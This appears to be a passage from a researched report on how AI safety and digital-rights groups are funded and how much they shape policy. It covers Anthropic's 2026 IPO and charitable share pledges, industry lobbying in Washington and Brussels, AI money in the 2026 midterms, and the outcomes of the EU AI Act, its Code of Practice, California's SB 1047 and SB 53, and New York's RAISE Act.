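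Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public, raised a record $81.3 billion from 980 million shares at $83 each. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17. Five days later they closed at $81.91, after falling as low as $75.61, according to *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026). By 4 December they had recovered to $91.88, according to *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (EconoTimes, 2026).

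Anthropic and its staff have set aside many of these shares for charity. According to Canelakes, a company-owned Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company. About half of Anthropic's employees have pledged shares worth around $23 billion in total through a donation programme. Anthropic matches pledges three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones, which should add roughly $53 billion. At $95 a share, the fund, pledges and matching gifts would together be worth about $156 billion.

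Each $1 change in the share price therefore changes the total by about $1.6 billion, nearly as much as all the listed funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026. The shares meant for charity lost almost $60 billion between the opening price on 19 November and the low on 24 November.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have also promised to give away 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price. The company's filing calls these promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so nobody could enforce them in court.

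Little of the money is available yet. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day (Dina, 2026, *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*), but many cannot sell or donate most of what they own until spring 2027. The co-founders may have to wait until November. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on.

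It is also unclear how much will go to groups working on AI. Anthropic has not published a timetable for the Public Benefit Fund's grants. Nonprofits hope to steer some of the new wealth towards causes ranging from global health to animal welfare, but Pollard writes that the donors' priorities are still in question. Some AI wealth is already going to causes unrelated to AI. Anthropic recently promised $50 million, separate from the Public Benefit Fund, to charities in the San Francisco area, and the first recipients included a food bank, a winter shelter and a firefighters' toy programme.

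Berger's projection that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy has the same limitation. He was repeating a calculation by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated in May 2026 that share listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in charitable assets. If the owners gave away 10% a year, that would be $37 billion, which Berger rounded up. The $37 billion would be about 6% of the $617 billion that Americans gave to all charities in 2025.

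Both numbers in the calculation are doubtful. US private foundations generally have to pay out only about 5% of their assets a year, which would reduce the $37 billion to $18.5 billion. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also put off its listing until 2027. When Smith asked how large Coefficient itself might become, Berger said he had "basically no idea", because Anthropic's donors were individuals who would make their own decisions.

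Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on the market value of the companies being scrutinized. This applies more to the money expected in the next few years than to past grants. Coefficient built the field largely with a Facebook fortune, and Facebook's parent company, Meta, sells advertising and also develops AI.

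### What an 80% fall would do

An 80% fall in AI valuations would be severe, but technology shares have fallen almost that far before. The Nasdaq Composite index lost 78% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002.

If AI shares fell by 80%, the effect on a group would depend on how much of its budget comes from donors with AI fortunes and how much of those fortunes is in AI shares. If donors always give the same percentage of their wealth, the group's percentage loss is 80% multiplied by both proportions. For example, a group that gets 80% of its budget from such donors, who hold only AI shares, would lose 0.8 × 0.8 × 1, or 64%, of its income.

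| Share of budget from donors with AI fortunes | Share of those fortunes in AI | Income lost | Left from $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 64% | $3.6 million |
| 80% | 50% | 32% | $6.8 million |
| 30% | 100% | 24% | $7.6 million |
| 30% | 50% | 12% | $8.8 million |

A group might have 40 staff, each costing $250,000 a year including rent and computing, and six months' spending in reserve. That reserve would be $5 million, and in the table's worst case the group would have a yearly shortfall of $6.4 million. If it kept everyone, it would run out of money in a little over nine months. If it immediately halved its spending, the reserve would last about three and a half years, ignoring redundancy pay. The director would have to dismiss 20 people without knowing whether the market would recover, and shares that have fallen 80% must rise fivefold to return to their old price.

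Donors may not cut their grants in proportion to their losses. Some would keep their grants steady by giving away a larger share of their remaining wealth. A donor with $1 billion in AI shares who gives $100 million a year would have $200 million after the fall, enough for two more years at the same rate. Others would stop giving to avoid selling shares at a low price. Grants already received in cash would be safe, so a group with two years of funding in its account would have time to adjust.

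Two financial losses in 2022 affected recipients of donations in different ways. Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund started in February and gave AI safety projects roughly $32 million by August, equal to more than 40% of what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety that whole year. FTX went bankrupt in November. The fund closed, and many recipients of its most recent grants had to return money through the bankruptcy process. Meta's share price also fell steeply that year, and Open Philanthropy reduced its planned donations to GiveWell's recommended charities for the year from $500 million to $350 million. The cut was serious, but the charities still received most of the money they expected. A fall in AI shares would probably affect groups more like the fall in Meta's shares did, because a donor who lawfully owned the shares would not normally have to ask for past gifts back.

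But the fall would hit many groups at once. If all the AI safety money expected for 2026 fell by 64%, the groups would receive about $1.1 billion less than expected. Humanity AI's entire average yearly budget would cover less than a tenth of that, even if its foundations stopped funding everything else. Digital-rights groups would then face more competition for grants, even though few of their own donors had lost an AI fortune. The older foundations also invest in the stock market, so a fall this large would probably reduce their endowments too.

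A fall in Anthropic's share price would do less harm to the total supply of money than to groups that had already spent what they expected to receive. At the price of 4 December, the charitable shares in Anthropic's fund and staff programme would be worth about $151 billion. After an 80% fall they would still be worth about $30 billion, or 17 times the AI safety grants expected for 2026. Most of that money may go elsewhere, but a group that had not expanded in anticipation of it could still be better off than it was in 2025.

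Some effective altruists see an advantage in holding AI shares, a strategy they call mission hedging. If AI advances quickly, the shares should rise and donors will have more money when safety work is most urgent. If AI advances more slowly than expected, donors lose money but the danger is also smaller. The strategy works only if share prices follow AI progress. Competition could destroy AI companies' profits while their models kept improving, and a serious accident could make investors sell just as governments asked METR or Redwood for help.

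## How do their resources compare with the AI industry's?

Funders will probably give AI safety about $1.8 billion in 2026. In the first half of that year, 11 of the largest technology companies and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million lobbying the US government, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). The groups can spend little of their much larger sum on lobbying, because most of the grants pay for research and a 501(c)(3) can spend no more than $1 million on lobbying however much it raises, a limit that companies don't have.

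### Lobbying in Washington

The best count of AI lobbyists comes from Public Citizen, which itself campaigns for AI rules. For its report *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched US federal lobbying disclosures for mentions of AI, data centres and autonomous vehicles. They found that 3,570 people, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists, lobbied on these subjects in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022.

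Many lobbyists have several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 pairings, or 82%. Unions, universities and advocacy groups accounted for the rest. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists working on AI, and Microsoft had 63.

The corporate count includes Walmart, Netflix and the American Hospital Association, which buy or use AI and may want different rules from the companies that build it. Most of the lobbyists also work on other issues. The 1,094 pairings on the other side also include universities, many of which care more about research funding than about regulation, so the number of lobbyists working for groups that want stricter rules must be smaller.

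The difference in spending is larger still. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund — Lobbying Spend* puts that group's lobbying for the year at about $420,000, although the site's automated check could not confirm the figure. Meta spent $19.7 million in the first nine months of 2025, or about $420,000 every six days, according to Issue One (2025).

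Meta has kept up this pace. It spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). In the second quarter, six companies, including Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI, together paid 324 lobbyists, about three for every five members of Congress.

Some of this money supports regulation. Anthropic lobbied on AI safety standards and export controls, among other issues, and spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). It spent $1.97 million in the second quarter, compared with OpenAI's $1.2 million. Companies that disagree on safety rules can still work together on other issues. Tanglis and O'Grady note that both Anthropic and OpenAI belong to the Data Center Coalition, a trade group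 that lobbies the White House.

Lobbying spending by AI developers is also growing faster than that of older technology companies. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same three companies total $4.4 million. The two organisations evidently count differently, so the growth rate is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

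### Lobbying in Brussels

Technology companies spend more on lobbying the EU than any other industry. LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), written with Corporate Europe Observatory, adds up what companies and trade associations declared in the EU Transparency Register by May 2026. The 23 technology lobbyists with budgets of at least €1 million together declared €73 million a year, 58% more than in 2020. Meta declared more than €10 million, Amazon €9 million and Apple €8 million. Meta's lobbying budget is larger than the combined yearly income of EDRi's office, ECNL and AlgorithmWatch. They have about €7.3 million, which also has to pay for research, legal work and grants.

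Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, gives an earlier total from the same two organisations of €151 million. That figure is twice as high because it covered the whole digital industry, including companies and associations that declare less than €1 million. The industry had the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, up from 699 in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. By comparison, EDRi's office has seven people working on policy.

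All these figures cover digital policy in general. They also depend on the accuracy of declarations that EU officials rarely have time to check. LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory left out 16 of 189 large corporate budgets because the amounts looked implausibly high, and they suspect other companies of declaring too little. The register has no comparable total for civil society because nonprofit groups declare only their overall budgets.

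EU decision-makers have met Google 302 times, Apple 257 times and Amazon 239 times since the 2024 European election, according to a *Financial Times* count reported in *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026). *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already among the American companies that meet the Commission most often.

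LobbyControl cites an analysis of the meetings commissioners' personal staff held in 2025 on all subjects. Companies had 40% of the meetings, business associations 29% and nongovernmental organisations 16%, down from 22% under the previous Commission. The imbalance was greater at the five workshops the Commission held before it proposed the Digital Omnibus, its package to simplify and delay parts of EU digital law. Of the 138 participants, 114 were companies and nine were civil society organisations.

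Money explains only part of this. A large budget pays for staff to request meetings and prepare for them, but officials choose which requests to accept. The present Commission's main aims include simplifying rules for business, so it would probably hear more from companies even if both sides had the same budgets.

### Expertise

Companies can outbid any nonprofit for technical staff. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered one young AI researcher about $250 million over four years, enough each year to cover GovAI's annual spending five times over. Such offers are rare, but ordinary employees of AI companies also receive stock, which a nonprofit cannot offer.

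The difference in computing power is just as large. Meta used about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train its biggest Llama 3 model in 2024, and developers have since built much larger clusters. The Center for AI Safety's shared cluster has 256 older, slower chips. Outside researchers therefore cannot train their own frontier model to study.

Testing a model takes far less computing than training it, and the developer usually supplies the model. METR's small staff could assess the internal models of four large developers once the companies gave them access. In evaluation, the groups therefore lack access more than skill, and a larger budget would not buy that access.

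AI companies can pay outside researchers to make their case. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit that investigates multinational companies, describes how they did this during debates on the EU's AI Act, Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act (which restrains the largest online platforms). A leaked Google memo proposed to "reset the political narrative" with the help of academics and think tanks. Before the European Commission had published its proposals, a Google-funded study by a Brussels think tank predicted the loss of two million jobs and €85 billion in economic output. The Commission's former chief competition economist quickly disputed the numbers.

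The same approach appeared in the debate on the AI Act. The Center for Data Innovation estimated that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost 20%. The centre is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank supported by Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, among others.

ITIF told SOMO that it would have reached the same conclusions without company money and that it sometimes criticises its donors. A study's funding does not make its figures wrong, but someone still has to check the assumptions, and the groups have fewer economists to do so. The more serious problem is that several studies paid for by the same few companies can look like independent confirmation. SOMO describes a 2021 discussion of the Digital Markets Act, organised with Apple, where no Apple employee was on the programme. Two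 speakers came from associations that Apple funds, and a third from a consultancy that worked for Google.

SOMO gives the example of the Connected Commerce Council, which sent members of the European Parliament voting advice on behalf of a list of small businesses. When journalists contacted the businesses, most did not remember signing. A lobbying firm ran the council, and Google paid for its work in the EU. The council replied that it discloses its partnership with Google on its website.

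SOMO campaigns against corporate power, and its main interviewees work or used to work for LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory. Its evidence about who funded whom is strong, since most of the organisations it names do not deny taking the money. Its evidence about the funding's effects is weaker. The Parliament dropped a full ban on advertising that tracks people online, which the companies had opposed, but both platform laws passed.

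Legislators should be equally careful with research from AI safety groups, since Coefficient may be the main funder of several think tanks that agree.

### The 2026 midterms

The industry appeared to start with a large funding advantage in elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that favours light regulation, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The network was modelled on Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry that had spent heavily in 2024 to defeat the industry's critics and support its allies. Some months before the vote, Axios' *AI+ Government* still described AI safety groups as far behind the industry in fundraising.

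By 6 November 2026, Leading the Future and its allies had spent $27.9 million, while the AI safety and populist committees opposing them had spent $44.4 million, according to a tracker run by the publication Transformer and cited by Gage. The largest of the opposing committees belong to the Public First network.

Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future still had more than $20 million in the bank, but campaign finance observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. Hashim and Irwin report that Brockman, a Leading the Future donor, withdrew a further $25 million after OpenAI employees objected.

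#### Why the totals differ

The $27.9 million and $44.4 million cover only independent expenditures, which are mostly advertisements and mailings for or against a named candidate. The three largest gifts to Leading the Future total $75 million. Its side's independent expenditures and the network's remaining cash total about $48 million, so roughly $27 million probably went on other things, such as staff, general advertising or payments to other organisations.

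Trackers also include different committees and stop counting on different days. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites Tech Influence Watch's total of $79 million across 68 seats, compared with Transformer's $72.3 million. Fundraising totals are much higher. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that the two biggest networks had raised more than $200 million by their own account but had spent only about $44 million on candidates by the end of June. Transfers between committees can also inflate totals. The Public First PAC sent about $1 million to its two party arms early in the year, so adding up all three committees' outgoings would count that money twice.

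Two omissions matter more because both leave out industry money. According to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, Meta set aside $65 million to elect state officials friendly to AI, which counts of congressional races exclude. If Meta spent it all, the industry's total would be about $93 million, more than twice that of its opponents. ABC News (2026) reported in April that Innovation Council Action, a group tied to two of President Trump's advisers, had promised to spend at least $100 million. The group is a 501(c)(4), and its filing requirements differ from those of a super PAC, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The industry's opponents outspent it on direct campaigning for Congress, but not necessarily on politics as a whole.

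#### The New York primary

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district on 23 June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

Leading the Future defeated its target but gained little on policy, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The advertising may even have helped Bores. On the eve of the vote, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) observed that it seemed mainly to have made him better known. For Public First, the result showed that a side with almost twice as much money could still lose. The campaign may deter other legislators even if the advertisements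 changed no votes, because a legislator who had written an AI law faced an $8 million campaign and did not get to Congress.

#### The general election

Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Among competitive races, it spent the most on South Carolina's Senate race, with $4.8 million for the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

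| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (outside safe seats) | Won: Jared Moskowitz (Florida) | Lost: Darline Graham (South Carolina), Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) |
| Public First | Won: Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | Won: Pete Ricketts (Nebraska). Lost: Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (both Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) |

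Moskowitz and Singer ran for the same seat, so the table covers 12 races. A Democrat won 11 of them. In the twelfth, Ricketts's main opponent was Dan Osborn, an independent. Fairshake spent almost $13.5 million against Osborn, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Anyone who knew the candidates' parties could have predicted nearly every result without knowing who had paid for the advertisements.

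*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and won control of Congress. Isolating the effect of AI money would require comparing races where AI groups spent money with similar races where they spent nothing, and even then those groups might have picked candidates who were already likely to win. Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won in San Francisco, where a swing between the parties hardly matters, but he was already one of the city's best-known politicians.

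The record of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together is hard to interpret for the same reason. Only one of their defeated targets, Jimmy Gomez in Los Angeles, was a Democrat. The national swing does not explain his defeat, but one race is too few to show that the attacks worked.

Win rates are poor evidence for either side. Fairshake claimed victory in 86 of its 93 races, but White found that 74 of the wins were in races where its candidate was already the favourite. It won 10 of the 18 competitive races.

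Local votes on data centres are better evidence of public opinion, because voters were deciding a specific issue. They went against the industry in 40 of 41 such measures across ten states. People object to data centres for many reasons, including electricity prices and water use, so the votes do not show support for testing frontier models. But they suggest that Leading the Future was promoting an unpopular cause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

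#### The industry's money on the other side

Some of the funding for groups that counter the AI industry's influence comes from the industry itself. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit arm of Public First, which is nearly 100 times what the Center for AI Safety Action Fund is thought to have spent on lobbying in 2025.

Sledge reports that Anthropic barred Public First Action from using its gift on elections. The restriction keeps the company's money out of the super PACs, but if the gift pays for lobbying and research, the nonprofit can save other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's leaders and staff also gave their own money to the super PACs, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

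The groups are therefore strongest in elections when they back rules that at least one large developer supports, such as safety standards for frontier models. PauseAI has no donor on this scale for a halt to development, and groups like EPIC have none for stronger privacy law. The populist committees are more independent of the companies, but they are much smaller than Public First. If Anthropic decided that existing rules were strict enough and Public First disagreed, Public First might have to find another major donor.

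### Where the groups are weaker or stronger

The AI industry badly outmatches these groups in lobbying, especially in Brussels, where the groups cannot use elections to compensate. In American federal elections, the groups are no longer the weaker side.

| Arena | The groups' position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying in Washington | Much weaker | Businesses and their trade groups have nearly five times as many lobbyist–client pairings on AI as all other clients combined |
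| Lobbying in Brussels | Much weaker | Meta's lobbying budget exceeds the income of three leading digital-rights groups |
| Building and studying frontier models | Much weaker | They lack the chips and cannot match company pay |
| Testing models | Level in skill, weaker in access | Developers decide what outsiders may see |
| Policy research | Roughly level for AI safety, weaker for digital rights | Safety think tanks have large donors, while digital-rights groups have few people to check industry studies |
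| Federal elections | Level or stronger, with Anthropic's help | They outspent Leading the Future in direct campaigning |
| State elections | Probably weaker | Meta set aside $65 million |
| Public opinion | Stronger | Voters distrust the industry, though not always for the groups' reasons |

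## Have the groups changed laws or company conduct?

The groups have changed several AI laws and one of OpenAI's most important plans, but almost never alone. They had the most success when someone with formal power, such as a senator or a state attorney general, had their own reasons to act, and the least when officials settled the details with companies after the public debate had ended.

### How researchers measure influence

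Political scientists often start by comparing what a group asked for with what the final text contains, a measure they call preference attainment. The result depends heavily on what the final text is compared with. The sponsors of California's SB 53, for example, lost nine-tenths of the maximum fine proposed in an early version of the bill, but they still won a penalty that had not existed before.

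A high score does not prove influence, because legislators may have already intended to do what the group asked. A group that stops a harmful amendment may seem to have had no effect, because the text stays the same. Groups also limit their requests to what they think they can get, which makes cautious groups look more powerful than ambitious ones.

Process tracing means reconstructing who did what and when, using drafts, meeting records, leaked papers and interviews. If a phrase from a lobbying paper turns up in the next draft and nobody else had suggested it, the paper probably influenced the draft. But several people usually press for the same change at once, and many important conversations leave no record. Proving that a group caused a change would require knowing what the law would have looked like without the group, which nobody can observe.

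Researchers can also ask participants who influenced the outcome. Ghodsy (2025) combined this with the other two methods in a thesis on another EU law, the European Media Freedom Act. Participants' answers need checking, because knowing the outcome can affect what they say. The European AI & Society Fund (2023) collected its grantees' accounts of their work on the AI Act in April 2023, shortly before the European Parliament voted on its position. The fund wrote its summary after the vote and took the result into account, which makes it easier to present a welcome result as an achievement.

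Governments have an incentive to exaggerate how much they listened to the public. *Lost in Translation* (2025) reports, for example, that Colombia's government announced that public feedback had improved its AI roadmap, but the final version appeared six days after the consultation closed and kept the draft's structure and content.

### What studies of AI consultations found

The European Commission consulted the public on AI in 2020, before it proposed the AI Act, and researchers have since analysed the responses. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, in *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023), found that every type of organisation supported some regulation but that businesses wanted laxer rules. They left open how much anyone had influenced the final Act. Loehr (2022), in *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics*, used software to compare texts and concluded that the smaller civil society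 coalition had done better than expected. But Loehr wrote two years before the Act became law, when most of the hard bargaining was still to come.

*What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden, compares position papers from the consultation with the final text of the Act, adopted in 2024. Lake kept 326 of the 440 papers and sorted their sentences by theme, such as innovation, fundamental rights or oversight. Papers with similar emphases formed six clusters. Companies and business associations wrote about 70% of the papers in the "industry-oriented" cluster, and nongovernmental organisations wrote 43.5% of those in the "rights-oriented" one. Lake then measured how closely each cluster's mix of themes matched that of the Commission's 2020 White Paper, an early statement of its plans, and that of the Act.

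Between the two documents, similarity fell most for the industry-oriented and innovation-oriented clusters, less for the rights-oriented cluster, and least for the cluster concerned with technical governance. Lake does not interpret this as a defeat for industry. A law has to assign duties and set procedures, so broad statements about innovation or ethics tend to drop out whoever makes them.

The method has another weakness as a measure of influence, because it mostly records a paper's topic and not its position. A company that wants less oversight and a charity that wants more could both score highly on oversight. Almost any regulation would also contain more about enforcement than the White Paper that preceded it, because the two are different kinds of document.

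Research on EU lawmaking in general is somewhat encouraging for the groups. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest Group Success in the European Union*, argue that business is less successful overall than citizen groups. This may be partly because many Commission proposals add regulation, so companies that preferred no law start from a worse position. Dür and colleagues also argue that business can protect its interests when few groups oppose it or when the European Parliament has a limited role. Both the number of opponents and the Parliament's role changed as the AI Act moved from legislation to implementation.

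*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 US federal consultations about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This is evidence against the idea that companies win by overwhelming officials with technical material, at least through public comments. It does not show that officials used the groups' evidence. The paper cites a study of 854 federal rules, which found that in about two-thirds of the cases where agencies referred to comments, they did not change the binding text.

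*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared submissions on President Trump's AI Action Plan with the plan itself and found that the plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development. It gave less attention to individuals' worries about how AI would affect their lives. A critic of the plan at the advocacy group Public Knowledge thought that experts had persuaded the White House on some points, such as the need for better AI evaluation (Public Knowledge's *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*). Both accounts could be right, because some AI developers had also asked for more evaluation.

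### The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI systems by their intended use. A model that can write poems, code and medical advice has no single intended use, so it did not fit this approach well. The Future of Life Institute began asking legislators to cover such models in 2021, more than a year before most politicians had heard of them.

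Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* attributes more influence to ChatGPT. The national governments were a week from finishing their draft when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and legislators then added new rules to a nearly complete law. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a six-month pause in AI development added to the alarm. But general-purpose AI was already under negotiation before ChatGPT. *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University that uses process tracing, follows the dispute from June 2022. The institute probably helped get general-purpose AI onto the agenda, and ChatGPT made it impossible for legislators to drop the subject.

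In June 2023 the Parliament voted for binding duties on the developers of these models, and the companies increased their lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 66% of the meetings members of the Parliament held on the Act that year were with corporate interests. For senior Commission officials, it reported 86% during the negotiations and 78% in a later count. Meta sent governments 134 pages of suggested changes.

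According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), two European start-ups had the decisive influence. Mistral AI, a French company with 22 employees, had a former French digital minister as its main lobbyist. Aleph Alpha, in Germany, had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. The founder of another French start-up, Dust, went to a dinner with President Macron and wrote afterwards that the state had made an announcement based on something the founder had said the week before. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of these models regulate themselves through codes of conduct.

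The final deal, in December 2023, fell between the two positions. It set only transparency rules for most general-purpose models. Developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing had further duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting, though according to Corporate Europe Observatory only GPT-4 was above the threshold at the time. Negotiators dropped most of the other binding duties the Parliament had proposed, including checks on fundamental rights.

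Wang concludes that the European start-ups had more effect than the large American companies, whose lobbying had failed to persuade legislators before June 2023. The start-ups could talk directly to their own governments, seemed more credible, and fitted the EU's wish to depend less on foreign technology. Corporate Europe Observatory agrees about the order of events but suspects that Mistral was also serving Microsoft, which announced a €15 million investment in it in February 2024. The timing is suggestive but does not show that Microsoft directed Mistral's lobbying. Macron wanted a French AI industry before Mistral existed, so the company may have supplied arguments for a position he would have taken anyway.

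The same text was a partial success for AI safety groups, which got legal duties for the largest models, and a defeat for digital-rights groups. The rights groups had a similar experience with facial recognition. Pop's *Protecting fundamental rights in the age of AI* describes how more than 100 organisations asked for stronger protections in November 2021 and how the Parliament took up many of their concerns in its 2023 amendments. France wanted to use the technology against crime and terrorism and pushed to soften the limits, according to the Green European Journal. The final Act bans real-time facial recognition by police in public, with exceptions for purposes such as responding to terrorist threats and searching for missing people.

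Rights groups won a requirement to assess how high-risk systems affect people's rights. AlgorithmWatch compared the final Act with the coalition's demands in *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* and judged the Act a disappointment overall.

### The Code of Practice

The Act left much of the detail for general-purpose models to a voluntary Code of Practice. The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting, and independent experts wrote the text. The Parliament had no vote on it, one of the conditions under which Dür and colleagues expect business to do well.

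Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with LobbyControl, describes the drafting process before the final version appeared. Nearly 400 organisations took part. Google complained that the others heavily outweighed model developers. They did in number, but the developers had their own workshops with the experts leading the drafting. Other participants submitted written questions in advance and voted on which ones the officials should answer. During meetings they could not speak or type comments, only react with emojis.

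Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft of the code. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human-rights organisation, recalled that officials told them only minor changes were still possible. Many groups had one or two people to follow the whole process. Reporters Without Borders walked out, while others stayed because they feared that leaving would produce an even weaker code.

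The lobbying papers are unusually good evidence of company influence on AI rules. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask the drafters to move large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that developers must assess to the optional list. The third draft made that change. It also replaced a duty to check the copyright status of other people's datasets with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information. This doesn't prove that the two papers caused the changes, since the Commission had by then made simpler rules a priority and the Trump administration was attacking European regulation. But the request was specific, the change followed it, and rights groups were asking for the opposite.

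The AI Office published the final Code on 10 July 2025. It requires developers who sign it to assess four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also usually requires outside evaluation of the riskiest models, which companies had resisted. These provisions are close to what AI safety groups wanted. The groups had an advantage partly because people from their field were writing the text. Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who warns of catastrophic risks, chaired one of the working groups, and a GovAI director was a vice-chair. Digital-rights groups mostly had to persuade the drafters from outside.

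Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, but Meta refused. The signatures are weak evidence of changed conduct, because all four companies had already published safety frameworks, but the Commission can now hold them to a common text.

### California and New York

SB 1047 was the first serious attempt by an American state to regulate frontier models. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in 2024, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored it. Developers of any model that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor every year. The attorney general could have sued them if the model caused a catastrophe.

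OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got several, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill by a large majority, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. Polls, some paid for by the bill's supporters, had found that most Californians favoured it.

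Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. They published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses, at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). In the final report, they favoured transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Wiener put all three into SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after his veto. The law did not require audits or a shutdown switch and created no new liability for catastrophes.

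The sponsors deserve substantial credit for SB 53 because they helped write it and supported it through the amendments. But they could not have passed it without Wiener, and Newsom set the limits. The bill also required little change from most large developers, which had already promised to publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic endorsed it before the final vote. The failure of SB 1047 may also have helped by making a disclosure law look moderate, though this is impossible to test.

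Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's RAISE Act with support from Encode and other safety groups, and both houses passed it in June 2025. The technology industry then lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, who proposed replacing most of the bill with language from California's SB 53. Legislators agreed to a weaker version, which she signed in December 2025.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as passed | RAISE Act, as agreed with the governor |
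|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | Law, September 2025 | Replaced | Law, December 2025 |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Developer must be able to shut the model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | 10% of the computing cost of training | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |

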